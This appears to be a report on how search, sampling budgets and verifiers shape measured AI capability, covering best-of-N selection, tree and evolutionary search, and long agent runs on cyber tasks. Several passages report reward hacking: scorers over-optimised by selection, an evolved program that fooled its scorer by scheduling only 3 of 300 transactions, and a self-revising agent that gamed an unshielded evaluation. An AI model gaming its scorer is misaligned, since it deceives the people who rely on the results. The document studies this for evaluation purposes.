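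Other comparisons found similar dependence between models' errors. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But Hossain and colleagues measured almost the same correlation among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models, so choosing judges from several companies may not make them independent.

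### Choosing the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of accepting or rejecting. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N candidates and submits the one with the highest score. A common scorer is a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two outputs people prefer. As N grows, the result depends more on how accurate the scorer is on the outputs it scores highest, so a scorer that is accurate on average can still select badly.

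To see why, rank all of a model's possible outputs for a prompt by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The chance that all N samples fall below rank u is u^N, so the best one has density N × u^(N − 1). If Q(u) is the share of outputs at rank u that are correct, then

success of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N − 1) du

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this identity to show how a small flaw can dominate the outcome. With 64 samples, the selected output comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time.

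Suppose that the lowest-scoring 90% of outputs are correct 30% of the time, and the next 9% are correct 80% of the time. The top 1% are never correct, because some feature of them inflates their scores. A random output is then correct 34% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 outputs raises this to 59%, but choosing from 100 lowers it to 29%, and choosing from 1,000 almost never gives a correct output. The average score of the chosen output rises each time the number of outputs increases.

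This is over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines its onset during sampling as the point beyond which the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. Selecting by the smaller models' scores first raised the gold score and then lowered it, in line with

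gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here, d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of outputs. The constants α and β depend on the scorer, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

Training the scorer on more data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. For their smallest scorer, a plain logarithm fitted almost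 as well. Both studies treated a model's scores as the truth, so they do not directly show how human judgements would change.

Gui and colleagues show that the effect of a larger N depends on how the score's errors are distributed. If the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed errors, accuracy keeps rising with N. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in the Laplace distribution, accuracy levels off above that of a random pick. If extreme errors are more common still, as in Student's t-distribution, the highest scores eventually come mainly from errors, and accuracy returns to that of a random pick. Accuracy can fall even lower if the errors vary most among bad outputs.

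In real data with 32 answers per prompt, the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer in only six of 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, all six on a programming benchmark. With one of those reward models, the highest-scoring of 32 answers was about 17 points less accurate than a random answer. But a sample of 32 answers can hardly reveal a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores, which a search over 10,000 answers would reach.

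An evaluator can reduce the damage by limiting N, or by choosing at random among high-scoring candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. On the six bad pairings, both methods improved accuracy by about nine points over always taking the highest-scoring of 32 candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that choose robot actions, where selecting less strictly by score helped only modestly.

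### Better verifiers and repeated trials

A measured ceiling depends on the verifier used, so it is weak evidence that the model itself has reached a limit. Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines many weak judges and reward models into one score, giving more weight to those it estimates to be accurate. It estimates the weights mainly from how much the verifiers agree with one another, and requires correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generating the answers, those Weaver selected averaged 87.7% accuracy across several reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

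Weaver's standard estimate assumes that verifiers make errors independently of one another, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. If they share errors, their agreement can look like evidence of accuracy. The benefit of using Weaver's scores also varies by task. Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest of Weaver's published scores gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when judges chose the answer. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judgement.

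A person who can test several candidates can also get past the ceiling. In the harder example above, only 4.3% of accepted candidates are correct, which is the ceiling for a system that submits one answer. A person who tests accepted candidates one by one with an error-free test has a 95% chance of finding a correct one within 68 tests. Without the verifier, this would take about 3,000 tests. The model has to produce around 3,260 samples to supply the 68 candidates, but this may take little effort compared with the tests.

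So a 4% success rate with one submission does not show that a capability is out of reach for someone who can make 68 attempts. An evaluator has to set the number of submissions to match the person or system in the threat being assessed. (The section on long agent runs describes an experiment in which agents receive truthful feedback on every submission.)

### How easily candidates can be tested in different domains

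A test's speed, its cost, and how often it accepts a wrong candidate determine how much search can add in a domain. Of the four domains below, the works above give direct evidence only for proofs. The comparisons for software exploits, laboratory work and persuasion are inferences from the formula and general features of those domains.

**Proofs.** A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle, with no false accepts, so success can closely follow coverage. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended claim. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also note that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof. Informal arguments need a weaker check, such as having one model attack a lemma that another proposed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI agents in economic theory, warns that the two models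 can share the same error. Surviving such attacks gives a claim some support but does not prove it.

**Software exploits.** An attacker with a copy of the target program can run a candidate exploit and see whether it gains the intended access. This test probably has a very low f and often takes only seconds or minutes, so coverage is a better guide to the risk than the accuracy of a model that only reads the exploit. But the copy may differ from the real system, and failed attempts on a live system may alert its defenders. Stroebl and colleagues analysed a similar trade-off for ordinary code. When the penalty for a false accept was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computation. An attacker who can test exploits on a private copy avoids much of that penalty.

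A laboratory experiment can take days or weeks, uses materials and may give an ambiguous result. If 1% of a model's proposed procedures work, a 95% chance of finding one requires about 300 tests, assuming every test is accurate. Those tests take five hours at one minute each, but nearly six years at one week each on a single bench. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery with AI, also concludes that checking becomes the limit when it takes far more resources than generating candidates.

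Screening could weaken this limit considerably. A judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02 would raise the share of working procedures from 1% to about 31%, so eight experiments would be enough for the same 95% chance. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a model can judge procedures that accurately, and an evaluator has to measure this ability separately from the model's ability to propose them.

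**Persuasion.** A model can score thousands of messages quickly, but its scores only predict how people will react, so choosing the highest-scoring message risks over-optimisation. Measuring the actual effect requires testing messages on people, whose responses vary. A standard randomised comparison needs about 8,000 people per message to distinguish one that changes 6% of minds from one that changes 5% (at 5% significance and 80% power). That is a large study for most researchers but may be routine for a company with millions of users, which could therefore search over messages much more effectively than an evaluator with a small panel. Even then, immediate responses would not show whether a change of mind lasts.

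## Measuring search that builds on partial results

Repeated sampling works only if a single draw contains the whole correct answer. Guided search, which scores partial results and samples further from the promising ones, can assemble an answer from pieces that the model wrote on different draws. The possible gain is very large, but it depends on how accurately the partial results are scored. Many published comparisons also give the search more computation than the baseline, which can overstate the gain.

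### Six steps with a check after each one

Suppose a task has six steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete run succeeds with probability 0.1^6, or one in a million. Thirty complete runs, checked only at the end, have about a 0.003% chance of including a success.

If a program checks each step, as with the five-step chain in the first section, and each step is allowed up to 30 draws, the chance of passing one step is 1 − 0.9^30, or 95.8%. The chance of passing all six is 0.958^6, or about 77%. This takes at most 180 step-sized draws, as much text as 30 complete runs. The average is about 52 draws, because most steps pass well before the thirtieth draw.

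Some of this gain comes from simply having a step checker. A program could use the same checker only to abandon each run at its first mistake and start again from the beginning. Failed runs would be short, and 180 draws would be enough for about 162 of them.

| Use of 180 step-sized draws | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 complete runs | 0.003% |
| About 162 runs, each stopped at its first mistake | 0.016% |
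| Up to 30 draws per step, keeping each step that passes | 77% |
| The same, but with unused draws passed on to later steps | 99.98% |

Stopping early makes success about five times as likely. Nearly all the rest of the gain comes from keeping the steps that passed. The last row shows that the cap of 30 draws per step lowers the chance of success, since a search that shares its budget across steps fails only if 180 draws contain fewer than six successes.

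The calculation assumes a perfect check, no dead ends and independent steps, meaning that every draw at every step has a 10% chance of success whatever happened before. Suppose instead that the model has a 20% chance on half of the steps and no chance on the other half. The average is still 10%, but all six steps are feasible in only one task in 64, so the success rate can't exceed 1.6% however many draws the program makes.

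An imperfect check lowers success more here than in a single selection, because its errors compound across steps. With the verifier from the previous section, which accepts 90% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones, about 83% of accepted steps are correct. All six accepted steps are correct only about a third of the time, and overall success falls from 77% to 27%. If the check accepts 10% of wrong steps, success falls to about 1.5%, which is still several hundred times the success rate of 30 complete runs. A program that can test the finished answer without error can also start again whenever the answer fails.

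A dead end is a valid step that does not lead to a solution, such as a correct rearrangement of an equation that makes it harder to solve. If half of the accepted versions of each of the first five steps are dead ends, the probability of success drops to 0.77 × 0.5^5, or 2.4%. To recover, the program has to return to an earlier step and try another version.

### Tree search over reasoning steps

Tree search keeps several partial solutions to build on. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that Wei and colleagues describe in their survey, the model proposes several possible next steps and an evaluator, also a language model, scores them. One selection rule keeps only the b highest-scoring partial solutions at each depth. With b = 5 and ten proposals from each, the program scores 50 partial solutions and keeps five. Another rule follows one branch and goes back to an earlier step when the branch's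 score is low.

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree, with a visit count and an average result for each node. In each round, the program walks down from the root to a promising node, adds a new step there, estimates how good the result is and updates every node on the path. A common rule for the walk is to choose the step a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result after that step, P(a) is the probability the model gave it, n(a) is the number of visits to it and N is the number of visits to the node above. The constant c sets how much the search favours neglected steps. Suppose one step has ten visits, an average result of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5, while another has one visit, an average of 0.4 and a probability of 0.2. With c = 1 the program picks the first step, and with c = 2 it picks the second.

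According to Wei and colleagues, updating a node with the best result below it suits code, where tests give a clear pass or fail, while averaging the results is more stable for mathematics, where scores are noisier. They give 16 to 128 rounds and a depth of 8 to 20 steps as typical for mathematics.

The scores can come from a process reward model, which developers train to judge unfinished work, or only from a check on the finished answer. Training a good process reward model requires costly step-by-step labels, and Wei and colleagues report that automatic substitutes are still limited to narrow domains such as mathematics. As in best-of-N selection, a longer search with a poor scorer risks over-optimisation, and here the program applies the flawed score at every step.

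### When it helps to keep failed attempts

Many reasoning models search without an external program. They write an attempt, notice a problem and try again with the failed attempt still in the context. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out when this takes fewer attempts than drawing fresh samples.

In the theory, a solution has up to n steps with at most W options at each. After a failed attempt, the model marks one step as wrong, and each mark multiplies that step's relative probability by e^(−η), where η measures how strongly the model responds. Marking the earliest mistake has a much larger effect than marking a late one, because it makes everything that follows from that mistake less likely.

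Suppose each step of the six-step task has ten equally likely options, one of them correct. There are nine wrong options at each step along the correct path, 54 in total, so the model can fail at most 54 times if every failure permanently removes the earliest mistake. If every failure removes only the complete answer that failed, the model needs about 500,000 attempts on average, still half as many as fresh sampling needs.

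Wolf and colleagues prove a more general result for marks that are sometimes late and only reduce a step's probability. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed for a success with probability 1 − δ is at most of the order of

nWm + (nW / (rη)) × log(1/γ) + (1/r²) × log(1/δ)

Here, r is the chance that the model marks the earliest mistake once that mistake has occurred in m failed attempts, and γ is the lowest probability that the model gives to a correct next step. With the other quantities fixed, this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of fresh samples can grow exponentially.

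The theorem requires γ to be above zero, so it doesn't apply where the model would never write the correct step. It also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has marked as wrong and can locate early mistakes. If the model detects mistakes up to Δ steps late, the bound grows exponentially with Δ. In the worst case that Wolf and colleagues analyse, the model marks only mistakes in the second half of the solution until none remain there, so the chance of a correct first step stays the same for 2^(n/2) attempts. Marking steps as promising is also risky, because raising the probability of a wrong step always lowers the chance of success.

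The experimental support is modest. When Wolf and colleagues planted single errors in arithmetic and equation-solving, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct identified the exact step with the error in a non-trivial share of cases. On competition mathematics, most self-corrections by a 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed its chance of success, while some lowered it and a few raised it a lot. Models also returned to steps they had already rejected, which Wolf and colleagues consider a major cause of failure.

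So failed attempts are worth keeping when a problem has many steps and the model can tell where it first went wrong. An evaluator can test the second condition by planting errors in correct solutions to similar problems. But the theory measures search in attempts rather than tokens, which leaves out the work of processing old attempts. A model that keeps everything has 54 old attempts in its context when it writes the 55th, and over the whole search it processes 1,485 attempts' worth of old text to write 55 new ones. This extra processing hardly matters if the alternative is a million fresh samples, but it could cancel a small gain.

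### Searching over plans before writing code

Another way to build on partial results is to vary the plan before the model writes any code. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, call their version PlanSearch. It works as follows:

1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem, such as "use binary search".
2. The program forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. This gives 7 combinations from three observations and 22 from six.
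3. For each combination, the model derives further observations, and the program combines those in the same way.
4. The model turns each resulting set into a plan, then writes a second plan after a prompt that calls the first one wrong.
5. It converts each plan into pseudocode and then into Python.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. PlanSearch doesn't score or select partial results. It keeps every observation, right or wrong, and tests only the finished programs. Its gain therefore comes from variety rather than from checking, which produced the gain in the six-step example.

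A separate experiment suggests why varying the plans helps. GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs for each plan. The success rates of individual plans clustered towards 0% and 100%, so writing more programs from a wrong plan rarely helps.

On recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% with one ordinary sample. With 200 samples, at least one program was correct on 55.6% of problems using repeated sampling and 77.0% using PlanSearch. The first PlanSearch program was often less likely to be correct than an ordinary sample, so the method is useful mainly to someone who can test many programs.

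These figures compare equal numbers of programs, although each PlanSearch program takes more computation to produce. Wang, Cassano and colleagues report a similar advantage at equal computation if the budget is large enough. For o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, PlanSearch raised coverage at 200 programs only from 90.8% to 91.3%. That may be because the model already explores several plans on its own, or because few solvable problems were left. PlanSearch generates all programs for a problem from the same first observations, so they are not independent samples. An evaluator should repeat the whole search several times to measure how much the result varies.

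### Evolutionary search over scored programs

In evolutionary search, a model edits complete programs and a scoring program selects which ones to keep. Google DeepMind's FunSearch produced new mathematical constructions this way in 2023. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) say in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and drew millions of samples, while its successor, AlphaEvolve, can edit files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

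An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. In each round, AlphaEvolve takes one program from its database as the parent and several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The model proposes an edit to the parent, the scoring function runs the edited program, and the database stores promising results for later rounds.

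Always editing the current best program would leave the search with many near-copies of it. AlphaEvolve's selection rule therefore combines two older methods. The first, MAP-Elites, groups programs by their traits and keeps the best one in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length as an example of such a trait. The second method divides the programs into separate populations, called islands, that evolve mostly on their own.

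Later systems let the model control more of the search. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent decides what to try next while a verifier scores the results. The scaffold periodically clears the agent's context, partly to avoid processing an ever longer history and partly to help the agent find new ideas. Other systems train the model on the target problem during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts that approach with AlphaEvolve, which keeps the model's weights fixed.

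### What AlphaEvolve found, and how new it was

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Each such method corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional array as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical program that searches for short sums and improved it through 15 successive edits.

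The scoring function ran each version from several random starting points. It returned the smallest number of terms found and the share of starts that reached this number. Because the score included this share, a version could improve it by finding a known solution more reliably, long before any version set a record. The function rounded the entries to whole or half numbers to ensure that the method was exact.

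*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and matched it for 38. It fell short on the other two. Novikov and colleagues also tested it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record.

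For most of these mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a search program rather than the construction itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. The results therefore show what a model can do with a lot of conventional computation and an exact scorer. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, because no program can score them.

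Critics soon pointed out that methods with fewer than 48 multiplications already existed. johnpmay's *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* gives an explicit program with 46. Novikov and colleagues had anticipated this objection in a footnote. The older methods rely on a × b being equal to b × a, which does not generally hold when a and b are matrices, so they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. This reply is sound, but it narrows the claim to methods that work recursively.

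Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, objected that the new method uses complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for ordinary matrices the true count would lie between 50 and 144. A later variant, listed in a catalogue at the University of Lille, largely answers this objection because it also needs 48 multiplications but has no complex coefficients.

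Davis also doubted the theoretical importance of the result. Applied repeatedly, the method multiplies large n×n matrices in time proportional to about n^2.79, but the best known bound was already about n^2.37. In August 2026, however, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* reported a better bound, found partly by using AlphaEvolve to design an optimisation algorithm. People chose the problem and the mathematical framework, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement to credit to AlphaEvolve.

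Davis's last criticism is the most important for measurement. The AlphaEvolve team published statements only of the problems on which it had made improvements, and did not say how much human time, computing power or experimentation with settings each result took. Google released AlphaEvolve to cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*), so outsiders have since been able to test it themselves. But this doesn't fill the gaps in the original record, so the published constructions give only a lower bound.

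### How much comes from the model and how much from the search

To measure how much each component contributes, researchers use ablations: they remove or replace one component and run the system again. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve performs better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones. Evidence on how much the search itself contributes is more mixed.

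In *MLEvolve* (2026), replacing the system's search method with a standard tree search reduced its medal rate on 22 machine-learning competitions from 82% to 68%, a difference of only three competitions. Removing the system's memory of earlier attempts reduced the medal rate by the same amount. *AVO* (2026) tested a system that optimises code for graphics processors, keeping the model and a 24-hour limit fixed. Without the component that intervenes when progress stalls, the best code for one task took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4. These ablations show that the design of the search matters, but none includes a run without search.

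*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on nine problems with a budget of $20 each. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A simple loop that showed the model earlier results matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. So on some problems the model, the problem description and the scoring program may account for most of the success.

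### Comparing methods at equal compute

A fair comparison of search with the baseline, repeated sampling, uses the same model, verifier and total computation for both. The baseline needs a tuned temperature, like any other coverage curve. Of these conditions, published comparisons most often miss equal computation, because they usually count candidates instead. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the differences in computation that counting candidates hides. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each pairing of method and task, and drew 8,000 independent programs per task for comparison.

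An evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolutionary candidates used more because their prompts contain the current program and some earlier ones. When both methods had the same number of tokens, the best evolutionary result was at most 5% better than the best independent one in 12 of the 15 pairings. It was 23–28% better in the other three, which all came from the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible.

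Oved and colleagues conclude that the published advantage of evolution is often an artefact of how search effort is counted. Their figures support a weaker claim, because changing the unit made little difference. Across the 15 pairings, evolution's average lead was 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens.

Checking the winning programs made a much larger difference in one case. On a task of scheduling database transactions, one method appeared to score five times as high as independent sampling, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer had accepted it. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and required all 300, the lead shrank to 2%. An evaluator therefore has to run both methods' best programs through a check that neither method could exploit during the search.

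The scoring program also needs protection from the system it scores. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), an agent could revise its own search procedure. After the researchers removed the layer that shielded the evaluation, two of three runs ended in reward hacking and produced no valid result.

Tokens are an incomplete measure of cost. Wei and colleagues propose a rough total for each task:

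total ≈ 2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + V

Here, P₁ is the number of parameters in the model that generates candidates, and T₁ is the number of tokens it processes. P₂ and T₂ are the same quantities for the model that scores them, and V is the compute used by other checks, such as running tests. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model reads and scores them, scoring uses almost nine times as much compute as writing. A baseline without a scoring model should then get nearly ten times as many samples.

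The last term can reverse the advantage. In the study by Oved and colleagues, independent sampling produced about six times as many programs for the same number of tokens, and the scorer had to run them all. If one evaluation takes 100 compute-hours, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible for AlphaEvolve, the extra runs would use far more compute than the saved tokens would have.

Both methods must also have access to the same verifier. If the search has a step checker, the baseline should be able to use it to stop bad runs early, as in the second row of the table above. Otherwise the measured gain combines the value of the checker with the value of building on partial results.

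Measuring search's lead over independent sampling at only one budget can understate what search adds. By the end of the test on the Heilbronn problem, doubling the independent samples improved the best result by only 1.37%. At that rate, closing a 23% gap would take about 15 more doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many samples. On a circle-packing task, the last doubling added nothing, so sampling might never close even evolution's 1–4% lead. The evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison stopped. Evaluators should therefore plot both methods' results over a range of budgets and report how much extra sampling would match the search, if any amount would.

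## Setting the compute budget for long agent runs

An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it act repeatedly, for example by running a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. A long run is a search within a single attempt, because the agent can try one approach, see it fail and try another. The evaluator has to stop the run at some point, usually when it reaches a token budget. If the budget is too small, a task that the agent would have solved with more tokens counts as a failure.

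*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the budget matters. The researchers, all at AISI, tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models attempted the first, a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks in which the agent exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string. Five models attempted the second, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network.

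Every model in the main experiment ran in the same simple scaffold, with a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. This lets a run continue beyond the context window, but any detail the summary omits is lost. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a separate judge model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row were equivalent.

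The researchers ran each task five times with oracle feedback, which truthfully tells the model whether a submission is correct, and five times without it. With feedback, the run ended at the first correct submission. Without feedback, the model saw only a message that its answer had been saved, followed by a prompt to refine the answer or try something different. They ran the cyber tasks only with oracle feedback, with caps of 50 million tokens for capture-the-flag and 100 million for The Last Ones.

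### Gains beyond the usual budgets

Published evaluations limit runs by tokens, turns or hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into approximate token budgets, then measured the gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to their own cap. The ± figures show the spread across models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top of usual range | Cap tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
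| FrontierMath | 12 advanced mathematics problems | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 command-line jobs | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software repairs | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains have spreads nearly as large as the gains, so some models benefited far more than others. Each FrontierMath problem is worth 8.3 points, and the average gain there is fewer than one and a half problems.

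The paper finds small gains on the two software benchmarks, while AISI's July 2026 summary reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The results differ mainly because they are measured from different starting budgets. Usual budgets run from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from about 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The paper measures from the top of each range, while AISI's summary starts near the bottom and so includes the part of the curve where most of the improvement happened.

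The 25% is probably also a relative increase, because AISI's matching figure of 22% for Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million tokens would, if it were in percentage points, exceed the whole 11.9-point gain from 64,000 tokens. Software scores ended at about 66%, so a relative rise of 25% would mean they rose from roughly 53%, a gain of 13 points. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens would miss most of that gain, while one who stops at the top of the usual range would miss almost none. Readers often can't tell where an evaluator stopped, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues tabulated gave no token budget.

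A low cap can also hide much of the progress from one generation of models to the next. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. On all six benchmarks with enough tasks for this analysis, newer models reached more tasks, and on five of them they solved those tasks more reliably. They used clearly fewer tokens on only four. The two-run rule guards against flukes, but it is too strict for some safety questions. An attacker may need only one success, but a task that a model solves 10% of the time would meet the rule in only 8% of five-run tests.

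### What resubmission and feedback add

Allowing further submissions improved results on all five benchmarks. Averaged over the two feedback conditions, the gain over the first submission ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without it.

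Without feedback, 98% of runs on that benchmark stopped because the model kept giving the same answer. Truthful feedback may help because it rules out a wrong answer and so gives the model a reason to try another. Runs achieved 90% of the gain after 12 or 13 submissions, mostly through many short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent could have guessed its way through the options.

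In the no-feedback scores, a run counts as solved if any of its submissions is correct. If the right answer is 15 and the model submits 12, then 15, then 18, the run counts as solved even though its final answer is wrong. These scores therefore partly measure coverage within a run, and a user who accepts the model's final answer may get the right answer less often than they indicate.

When McFadyen and colleagues scored no-feedback runs by the first or last submission instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The researchers report no loss on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct repair once they had it. That result can apply only to the last submission, since first submissions there scored 12.7 points below the best level reached. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions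 recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The realistic condition depends on the threat. Oracle feedback reasonably approximates the feedback available to an attacker who can test exploits. Someone who asks an expert-level question usually can't check the reply, so the score for the last submission is closer to what they would get.

### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their recorded runs to compare the coverage of one long run with that of ten shorter runs that split the same token budget. At the full cap, splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench (with the pass mark set at the median score). The gain was 6.3 points on TerminalBench and only 2.8 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

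Each short run has to be long enough to make useful progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs began to do better than one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro they needed 23 to 30 million. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run even at the cap, but the comparison used only twelve problems, so one or two of them may account for the difference.

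*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests that a run can also go on too long. It found that agents on open-ended tasks improved quickly at first, then slowed until independent sampling overtook them. The paper locates the point where the slowdown begins and uses it to decide when to start a fresh session.

The order can change again at very small budgets. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared independent samples with a loop that revised its code after feedback, using Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent samples solved 80% of the tasks and the loop solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93% and independent samples solved 78%. The best split therefore has to be measured for each kind of task and each budget.

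### Cyber tasks that take tens of millions of tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* raised the limits on capture-the-flag tasks well beyond normal practice. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and its partner Irregular, a security company, allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at AISI's cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the cost of such a test depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeats.

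The average success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If that trend continued, gaining another 25 percentage points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a follow-up to the AISI study by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains the straight-line trend in the average through individual tasks. The number of tokens that a successful run needs on a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success stays near zero at small budgets, climbs steeply around a certain budget and then levels off. The average can still rise smoothly when many tasks have their steep sections at different budgets.

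This makes failures at a small budget weak evidence about a larger one. Suppose half the runs on a task succeed within 40 million tokens, and the number of tokens needed follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two. Only about 2% of runs would succeed within 10 million tokens, and about one in 30,000 within 2.5 million. Repeated short samples with the same 50% chance of success by 40 million tokens would have a 16% chance by 10 million and a 4% chance by 2.5 million. The coverage curve for repeated sampling therefore gives some early warning of later successes, but long agent runs on a task may give almost none.

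#### The 80% time horizon

AISI summarises cyber ability as a time horizon. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time under the test conditions, as estimated from a curve fitted to its results. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task.

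AISI kept that low cap to compare models over time, and acknowledged that it understates what they can do. According to its July summary, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. The trend in horizons over the past year of releases is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the small budget, which the same increase in slope would shorten to about 2.9 months.

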